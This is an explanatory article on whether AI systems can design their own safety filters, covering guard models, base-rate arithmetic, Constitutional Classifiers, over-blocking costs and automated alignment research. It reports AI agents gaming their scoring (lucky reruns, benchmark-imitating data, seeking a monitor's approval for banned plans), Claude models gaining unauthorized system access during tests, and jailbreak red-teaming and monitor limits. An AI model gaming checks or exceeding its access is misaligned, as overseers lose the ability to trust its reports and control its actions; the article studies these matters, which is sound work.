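# Can an AI system design its own safety filters, and what would it need to know about itself?

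## What is a safety filter, and what would it mean for an AI system to design its own?

A safety filter is a software component that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs, or planned actions and blocks whatever a policy forbids. Companies that run chatbots use filters to keep people from getting help with things like making a nerve agent or sending fraudulent emails. For a long time, people designed these filters and software only ran them. Language models now do much of the design work too, and one proposal would give them all of it. A model could then design the filter meant to guard against that same model.

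A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network is good at predicting the next word across a very large collection of documents. A chatbot writes its answers by making the same kind of prediction, one word or piece of a word at a time. Nothing in this process prevents it from writing a recipe for nerve gas, so developers add safety training, in which they use examples of good and bad replies to adjust the weights further until the model usually refuses such requests. A refusal learned this way is only a tendency, and people keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around it.

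A safety filter is a separate component that doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can add, tighten or remove it without retraining the model. For instance, the workplace chat service Slack describes its guardrails as an extra layer on top of the safety measures already inside the language models it uses. Administrators can set Slack's content filters to "Maximum", "Default" or "None", but there is no such setting for safety training.

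Filters sit in three places. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the report of a 2024 meeting of more than 45 specialists, describes the two common ones. An input filter checks what the user sends, and an output filter checks what the model has written. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a simple input filter. A guard model (a language model trained or prompted to act as a filter) reads the query before it reaches the target model, the one being protected. The guard model writes a short verdict such as "Safety: Unsafe; Category: Violence", and a pattern-matching program turns that into one of three fixed labels: safe, unsafe or controversial.

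The third place for a filter is between a model and the world. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can send email, run code or spend money, and its filter has to check actions as well as text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) describes monitors that inspect each action and can stop the run. A filter might also cap spending or ask the user to approve anything that changes an account. Checking actions one at a time can miss a suspicious pattern across several of them. François and colleagues give the example of a banking agent, where a single transfer of $30,000 sets off a warning but three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning do not. They suggest filters that check the whole sequence of steps, possibly using a second agent. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a filter that corrects an unsafe action instead of just halting the agent. It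 works with any underlying model, provided its builders have a simulator that reliably shows which actions end badly.

### How people build one

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop helping with phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into giving up passwords. Somebody first has to write a policy that defines which requests the filter lets through. "No phishing" is too vague, because a bank's security team may want sample phishing emails to train its staff, and a customer may want to know whether an email she received is genuine.

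Then the designers collect examples, including hard cases, and label each as forbidden or permitted. Labelling tends to expose ambiguities in the policy, since two careful people will read the same rule differently. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) turned this into a procedure. Policy experts label a small set of examples. GPT-4, then the company's leading model, reads the policy and labels the same set without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choices, look for the ambiguity in the wording and rewrite the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy.

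The next part is the classifier, which does the sorting. A team can train a small model on the labelled examples, or give the policy itself to a guard model as a prompt. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, explains how to write policies for a model built to work the second way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* points out that a team can then change the policy quickly, because the model is given the rules when it runs rather than during training.

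Many classifiers return a score, so the designers must also choose a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms (permitted items that the filter blocks) but fewer misses (forbidden items that it passes). The direction is easy to get backwards. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "mild" mode that blocks an answer when the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.5 and a "strict" mode that blocks at 0.8, so the strict mode blocks less than the mild one.

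The designers then test the filter, ideally on examples not used to build it, and return to whichever step the failures seem to come from. Models can help with testing too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its own models to grade Claude's answers in safety tests before a release, with additional human review.

Tests of safety filters mostly show a trade-off between blocking harmful prompts and refusing safe ones. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter called Jev in front of a small language model and sent it 970 test prompts. The model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts without the filter and 2.4% with it, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A tiered version, which passed some of the prompts on to the model and then reviewed the answers, let through answers to 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the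 safe ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

Nearly three quarters of the prompts in the Jev study were harmful, a far larger share than in real traffic. In this respect, tests like this one make a filter look better than it would in use.

Take 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, which sounds excellent on both counts. It stops 95 harmful exchanges and misses 5. It also stops 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. The share of its flags that are right is therefore

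95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 8.7%.

More than nine flags in ten are mistakes. In general, if a share *b* of all exchanges is harmful, and the filter catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the share of flags that are right is

*cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on *f*. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add only five correct flags. To make even half the flags correct, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.0095%, roughly a tenth of what it was. If 1% of the exchanges were harmful instead of 0.01%, about nine in ten of the unchanged filter's flags would be correct. So to judge a filter, the designer needs to know its two error rates and have some idea of how common the harm is in the traffic it will screen.

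The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes something like this at Anthropic. Once the company discovered the gap, it had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every human message from the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Many of the flags were presumably right about the content, since red-teamers write alarming messages on purpose, but the review did not find an attacker.

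When a filter blocks requests instead of just flagging them, each false alarm gets in the way of someone's legitimate work. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hold up security teams responding to an attack, while the attackers work under no such restrictions. The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the problem is more than a matter of tuning. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, he repeats a warning he first gave with Katie Conrad in January 2024 that a guardrail has to avoid being either too restrictive or too permissive, and that none so far has done this well.

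### Author, judge and subject

A language model can play three roles in safety filtering. As author, it designs the filter by drafting the policy, making up examples, proposing a threshold and writing the tests. As judge, it works inside the finished filter, reading each exchange and returning a verdict. As subject, it is the target model, whose answers or actions the filter checks.

Existing systems combine the roles differently. The gpt-oss-safeguard model is a judge, and people write its policy. In the 2023 procedure, GPT-4 was a judge and also a minor author, because its explanations led the experts to rewrite their rules.

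*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents self-assessment, a technique in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another classifier, these figures don't include harm that both missed. In the imagined million exchanges, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 mistaken flags. That would be hard to accept in a filter that blocks conversations, but Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations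 that may involve harmful activity* notes that self-assessment only marks them for later investigation, and that separate safeguards do the blocking.

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, the software developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) sees a "circular dependency" in a model assessing itself. O'Shei grants that a large model understands a conversation better than a small moderation model does, but the small model was not part of the conversation in which an attacker talked the large one into helping.

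When a model designs its own safety filter, it is also the system being filtered. It might run the filter too, or it could leave that to a small classifier that shares none of its weights.

Most filters guard against misuse, where a person uses the model to do something harmful, but some guard against the model's own misbehaviour, which the user may not have wanted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concerns the second kind of case. In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had left the test environment open to the internet. In a fourth, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but a filter that screens users for bad intent would have found little,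 because the users were evaluators doing their jobs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly covers different defences for the company's internal use of its models, with monitoring after the fact and classifiers that block.

It is less strange for a model to be both the author and the subject of a filter when the filter targets misuse. A model can design a filter against phishing, for example, by drawing on what it has learned about phishing, but it has to draw on what it knows about itself to design one against its own misbehaviour.

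### The case for letting the model do it

The argument for the proposal is that human effort is the bottleneck. People write the policy, argue over the labels and review the filter's failures, while new models and new kinds of misuse keep arriving. OpenAI claimed in 2023 that its GPT-4 procedure cut a round of policy changes from months to hours and spared moderators some of the strain of reading vile material. Semafor reported that the method then performed better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

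Scale is another reason to use AI for this work. Anthropic had roughly 141,000 transcripts to search for incidents like the ones above. It gave the search to AI agents because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain another incident, so the example also shows a weakness of automated search.

A frontier model has also learned more toxicology and malware analysis than any one policy team, and in more languages. The languages matter because most of the guard models that François and colleagues surveyed worked only in English or a handful of languages. The strongest version of the proposal is therefore that a capable model can write a more detailed policy than people can, produce and label far more examples, try thousands of attacks on the resulting filter, revise it the same afternoon, and repeat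 the process for every new release. If models improve faster than people can design filters, handmade filters will always be out of date.

The idea of an AI system designing its own safety filters grew out of the larger idea of automating alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and gave it four years. It reasoned that existing methods depend on people supervising AI, that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that AI would therefore have to help evaluate AI and search for its faults. A safety filter is a small and fairly concrete part of that programme.

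The aim outlasted the team, and Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes the debate in 2026. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, still holds that building a model as good as people at alignment research, and more trustworthy, is a "much easier" problem than aligning a superhuman model directly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, fears that without automation humanity will get "left in the dust".

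Anthropic's researchers made a bolder claim in 2026, writing that automating one kind of alignment research is "already practical". In August Anthropic reported that Claude had found fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, as measured by benchmarks. It also reported that a monitor had caught attempts at cheating in 2.4% of the research transcripts. The fixes changed how models were trained, so they are evidence about filters only by analogy.

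The critics in Transformer's account are less impressed. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, says that models are better at sounding right than at being right, and that a chatbot's good behaviour is very little evidence of how a more capable system would behave when working on its own. Leike concedes that the field is working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman yet.

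Apart from whether it can be trusted, the main objection to a language model designing its own safety filter is that the designer must know where the guarded system goes wrong, and that a language model does not understand its own behaviour well enough to know this. Its filter would then be weakest where the model is weakest, because the same blind spot would cause both the fault and the lack of a rule against it.

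## How does a model build a filter from written rules?

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described a filter and used language models to write much of its training data. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a field. Their concern was weapons of mass destruction, where a person without training would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, so one lucky reply wouldn't be much use.

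The method starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the filter must block and what it must allow. Anthropic had earlier used the word in Constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers. Here the constitution is a specification for making training examples.

### From rules to a working filter

The researchers set the rules. In their constitution for chemical weapons, the harmful section covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, as well as getting around export controls. The harmless section is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, soap and fireworks, but also making a fake ID and running a phishing scam. The last two are listed as harmless because this filter was only for chemical weapons, and a classifier that flagged anything alarming would have learned the wrong boundary.

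Adding examples generated from the harmless half of the rules improved the classifiers' resistance to jailbreaks by over 40%, with the same rate of false alarms. These examples help because a filter that confuses cooking with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold for blocking to avoid refusing questions about cooking, and so it misses more attacks.

A language model then wrote the examples. An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write many of them, so the researchers used a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones. It wrote queries in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and a refusal labeled as a harmful answer would mislead the classifier, so another model removed the refusals. Each example got its label from the part of the constitution that had prompted it, so nobody had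 to label them one at a time. The researchers also added harmless text from outside contractors.

The researchers then varied the examples so that the classifier would not learn a single style of question. Software translated and paraphrased them, changed the standing instructions before them, and wrapped them in known jailbreaks. For the first version of the filter, a helpful-only model also read descriptions of jailbreak techniques and invented new attacks. People still judged the quality of the data, and the researchers left this material out of a later version after finding that its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden ones and made the labels unreliable.

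They then fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on these examples to make an input classifier and an output classifier. As the target model writes, the output classifier estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the answer stops there.

Training the output classifier takes some care. Call its score at token *t* *s*ₜ. In use, only the highest score so far matters, since a low score later on can't restart an answer that has already stopped. Training on the highest score alone is unstable, however, because then only one token in each answer produces a correction. The researchers therefore trained on a blend,

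*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) · *s*ₜ + ω · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

and raised ω steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Early on every token counts, and by the end the training matches the way the filter works in use. In a check on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the finished filter stopped the answer too late, after something harmful had already come out, in 117.

Classifiers did best when they started from a raw language model with no safety training, which bears on whether to give this work to a model at all. Sharma and colleagues think safety training gives a model its own idea of harm, which then conflicts with the rules. For example, the model might treat all talk of explosives as dangerous when the constitution covered only chemical weapons.

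The last step was to set thresholds for the two classifiers. The researchers first decided how many harmless questions the filter could refuse. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the rate of these false alarms could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than without the filter. On two other sets, the limit was 5%. An automated search then tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

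Like a phishing filter, this filter required knowledge of the subject. The model did not need to predict its own behaviour, because the rules were about chemistry and the jailbreaks started from techniques people had already found by attacking models.

### What the tests found

The results come from two different filters. Human red-teamers attacked a prototype, and the researchers ran automated tests on an improved version with a new constitution.

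To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. The prototype used fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. Participants knew how the system worked and had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. The paper's figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from this range.

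None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant got answers to more than six questions across all their reports. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

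An attacker who gets six answers out of ten might still fail to build a weapon. Suppose the weapon takes 50 steps, and the user gets a step right 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Without the filter, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 1 in 13. With the filter, suppose the model gives full answers for 60% of the steps, as it did for the best red-teamer, and half-detailed ones for the rest. The chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 is about 1 in 470,000. Sharma and colleagues offer their version of this calculation only as an illustration. Real steps aren't independent, and a user who gets a bad answer can ask again.

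The prototype's great weakness was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell that.

Its grading was also open to question because models did it, comparing each answer with a checklist drawn from unguarded answers. Red-teamers scored well by asking softened versions of the questions or by getting very long answers that picked up points. The researchers concluded that people had mostly beaten the grader and not the filter. That may well be right, but it weakens the case for letting models do the acceptance testing as well.

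The improved version used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to guard a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. The tests used 5,681 attempts built from tricks that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Running the system took 23.7% more compute, and refusals on real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. That small rise was measured on the improved version, not on the earlier one that people spent thousands of hours attacking.

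The 0.38 points also come from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so they amount to about 19 extra refusals. Chemists are the most likely to be blocked by mistake. On chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked another 3.4% beyond those Claude itself had refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of technical questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some of the mistakes happened because the small ones had learned too little chemistry.

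### A harmless twin for every harmful example

Anthropic did not release its classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a similar filter whose weights anyone can download. The filter checks only what the user sends, not the model's answer.

Astroware fixed the entire constitution before generating any data. The constitution has 46 sets of rules, divided into 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful subcategory includes notes on the legitimate requests most easily mistaken for it. For example, someone planning arson and a fire investigator might both use the words "accelerant" and "pour pattern". The generating model therefore writes a harmful prompt and a harmless version together, keeping the topic and vocabulary and changing only the purpose. A classifier trained on both can't rely on the word "accelerant" alone. Harmless prompts close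 to a boundary make up 48% of the 1.26 million records, compared with 35% for harmful ones.

Astroware also keeps each pair together when it divides the data for training and testing. If the harmful prompt were in the training set and its twin in the test set, the classifier might score well only because it remembered the topic.

Models also check this data, and people had to notice when the checks went wrong. An early version translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. In another case, a model refused in Swahili to translate something, and the refusal went into the data as a harmless example because the software looked for refusals only in English. In a small trial with Amharic, the model checking translations rejected 29 of 30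 that manual review found to be accurate. Astroware switched that check off for several African languages. The sceptics predict failures like these, in which bad data appears where the models doing the work are weak.

On seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best rival Astroware tested. The larger model averaged about 92, but *HaloGuard 1.0* contains two different sets of error rates for it (4.7% false alarms and 7.7% misses in one table, 3.5% and 9.6% in another), so it is hard to tell how much the extra size helped.

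Performance was far worse outside English. The smaller model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The larger model, about five times the size, still flagged 60.7% and 52.6%. Astroware attributes this to limited coverage of these languages in the training data. A filter that blocks most harmless questions in a language is close to useless there, even if its average score is good.

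The filter's miss rate also depends on what counts as harmful. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its filter's apparent errors against its own constitution and decided that the benchmark's label was wrong in just over half of them. For example, one benchmark had marked "Create 20 paraphrases of 'I hate you'" as harmful. With those labels corrected, the smaller model's miss rate falls from 9.5% to 3.1%. Many of the corrections look sensible, but Astroware judged the labels by the same rules it had used to build the filter, so accepting the lower figure means accepting those rules.

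### When the software drafts the rules too

In the two pipelines above, the rules come first and a model works out the examples. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes the reverse order. Dave Willner, a co-founder of the content moderation software company Zentropi, wanted to catch requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs, which users had been sending in large numbers to Grok, xAI's chatbot. He described the problem and supplied examples from the social network X, and Zentropi's software generated a labeller, a filter that marks whether each request matches the policy. It took about half an hour to get a solid draft and another half hour to refine the difficult cases.

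A prototype AI agent had helped Willner find the examples. The labeller caught indirect phrasings that Willner says he had never specified, and it did not flag requests for new images of fictional characters. So the model helped shape the rules here, and Willner's role was closer to saying what he wanted and checking the result.

The labeller runs on a model called CoPE, which, like gpt-oss-safeguard, takes its policy as a prompt. Willner says even the leading models tend to classify content by their own safety training instead of the policy they are given, so Zentropi trained CoPE specifically to follow the written policy. Anthropic had run into much the same problem when it chose a starting model for its classifiers.

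It is unclear how well the labeller works. Willner is describing his own company's product, and he says he hasn't tested it on a second dataset, where he would expect it to do somewhat worse. He also picked a favourable case, because people asking Grok for these images mostly weren't trying to hide it, while someone seeking nerve-agent instructions probably would be. In Anthropic's experiments, versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that worked only from a prompt stopped fewer jailbreaks than the fine-tuned classifiers and cost more to run. But none of them had CoPE's special training, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the labeller.

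Willner concedes that the approach needs rules that people can apply consistently, and that "this feels creepy" may not be one.

### What over-blocking costs

Anthropic deliberately set the filters on Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, to err on the side of blocking. When a filter fires, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. At launch Anthropic said that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch got the writer switched to the weaker model. The question worked normally soon afterwards. By then Anthropic had moved from the 2025 design to a successor that was cheaper to run and, according to Understanding AI, better at catching harmful requests.

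The mistaken protein answer resulted from a choice about how much to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company believes are probably harmless but blocks anyway, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than ever before. In biology it blocked almost all requests, reasoning that the alternative was to delay the whole model's release for weeks or months.

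Anthropic had a less defensible plan for requests about building advanced language models, which was to make Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user. Researchers objected loudly, partly because nobody could then trust a test of the model, and the company switched to a visible downgrade within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that users might see more false alarms as Anthropic refined the classifiers. Users can at least report a visible false alarm or take the question elsewhere.

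The warning proved accurate for programmers. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so, the new classifier gave programmers more false alarms in order to block something that wasn't very dangerous.

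*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August by revising the constitution, the written rules used to train it. Staff spent several weeks adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked it. In Anthropic's own tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often, and questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still little use to a professional biologist. Anthropic is much less precise about harm that the new filter might miss, saying that it would still "generally trigger" on dangerous and dual-use research.

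A model can generate new examples quickly once it has new rules. Here, people still had to decide case by case which biology questions should be answered, and that took weeks.

Fable 5.1 came out in September, and Anthropic reports that it raises 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. The company attributes part of the drop to a policy change that lets users ask the model to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. Some requests the filter used to block are now allowed, so a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones can't explain the whole drop.

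## Can AI agents improve safeguards without human ideas?

When developers train a filter from a constitution, people choose the method and a model supplies the examples. Anthropic has also tested whether models can come up with the methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes the August 2026 experiment in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner left AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways of training out ten kinds of alignment failure. The agents found fixes for all ten.

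The ten faults include sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading. Public benchmarks (standard tests) already measure all ten, so an agent could check whether an idea worked without asking a person. For each fault, the researchers picked a small open model that was prone to it. For deception they picked Gemma-2-2B, which can state a fact correctly and then contradict it when a user applies pressure.

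In each run, four "librarian" agents first search the web for earlier work and write it up as recipes. Five research agents then work on the same fault in parallel. Each reads the recipes and a shared leaderboard, picks a method, and writes a short paper explaining it before seeing any result. After a monitoring model approves the code, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where the other agents can read it. The agent then starts on its next idea and continues for up to 48 hours.

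Every fault has three to five benchmarks. On each, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

A model that goes from 0.50 to 0.95 has closed 0.9 of its gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose one method closes 0.6 of the gap on all three, and another closes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Both have an ordinary average of 0.6, but the second has a geometric mean of only 0.42. If it had made no progress on the third benchmark, its geometric mean would be zero. This scoring discourages methods that work on only one test, which matters because Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark gave no fix that carried over to others.

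A model can also get safer by getting worse at everything, so the scoring program rejected methods that clearly lowered results in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues accept that the check only rules out a collapse. The statement in Anthropic's own summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is too strong.

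### Agents against people

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The researchers hid one benchmark per fault from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better on almost every fault when tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios, talks to the target over several turns and grades its behaviour. The Petri result is the most convincing because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, whereas the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to decide which methods to take forward.

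For comparison, the researchers recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had published a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. Agents could see their scores and try again, while people could not revise the ideas they submitted. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, a problem that revision might have fixed. The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it includes some luck. The published chart for deception makes the difference look even bigger by comparing the agents' 85% with 20% for the humans, which is an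 average over six people's proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%.

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), did let people revise their work. It studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days refining four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

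So the agents' lead in August probably isn't all due to the rules of the contest. But the April methods didn't generalize reliably. The best one, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the second best made coding performance worse. When the researchers applied the best one to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they saw no statistically significant improvement. They had tried only one idea there, with a simple scoring method, so the result may reflect the limits of the trial more than those of the approach.

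In August, the researchers started 30 runs from one of the ideas people had submitted and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. But the agents in both groups had read the same human literature, and they stuck closely to it. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent proposal both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap, down from 29.4% with it, although this compares only one run of each kind.

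In April, people had instead helped by giving every agent a vague starting suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. So the agents could make progress without new ideas from researchers, but they did it mostly by recombining and tuning what researchers had already published.

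### How the agents cheated

Chen and colleagues expected cheating and designed the experiment to prevent it. A monitoring model checked each method's code and rejected any that copied answers from a more capable model, used benchmark data, or had a larger model write the training examples. Another monitor checked that the code did what the agent's paper described. The scoring program ran only approved code, and agents had to apply for approval again if they changed a line. The hidden benchmarks were stored in a separate user account that the agents had no permission to open.

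After the runs, another monitor read the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same model hoping to get a better score by luck. "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model," one wrote. Ten methods used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to get a banned plan approved by the reviewer (some methods fell into more than one group). One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that its examples did exactly what a sycophancy test does, and planned to defend them as "a generic pressure pattern". Only one cheating method reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

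The 2.4% rate counts only cheating the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal its bad intentions in its reasoning. The company warns that later models might not. The agents in this study also weren't trying very hard to hide their cheating.

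In the April experiment, agents cheated in cleverer ways. On the mathematics tasks, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the weak teacher. On a coding task, where the strong model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against some tests and read off the result. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries, which would have raised the score without teaching anyone anything about supervising a stronger model.

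An agent building a filter would have similar opportunities to take shortcuts. The early HaloGuard filter accidentally learned to treat non-Latin writing as dangerous. An agent under pressure to raise a score might find a shortcut like that and not report it.

### Fixing another model's known faults

These experiments differ from the proposal that a model should design its own filter. The agents retrained other models, usually far smaller ones, instead of writing filters for themselves. The benchmarks had already identified Gemma's weaknesses, so Claude could repair them without knowing anything about its own.

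Chen and colleagues also tested larger models. Teams of 12 agents worked for a week each on two open models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, and reduced all ten faults at once. In the test closest to the proposal, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Its data set had only about 2,400 examples.

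That is an impressive result for so little data. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test, as it had been for the smaller models. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would last through the long reinforcement learning (training by reward) that models go through for other tasks. Sonnet 5 was also still repairing a related model rather than itself, and it used the audit to identify what to repair.

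For filters, the most important limitation is that agents depend on existing tests. Some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues point out that agents then have nothing to work towards. An agent writing a filter would have the same problem.

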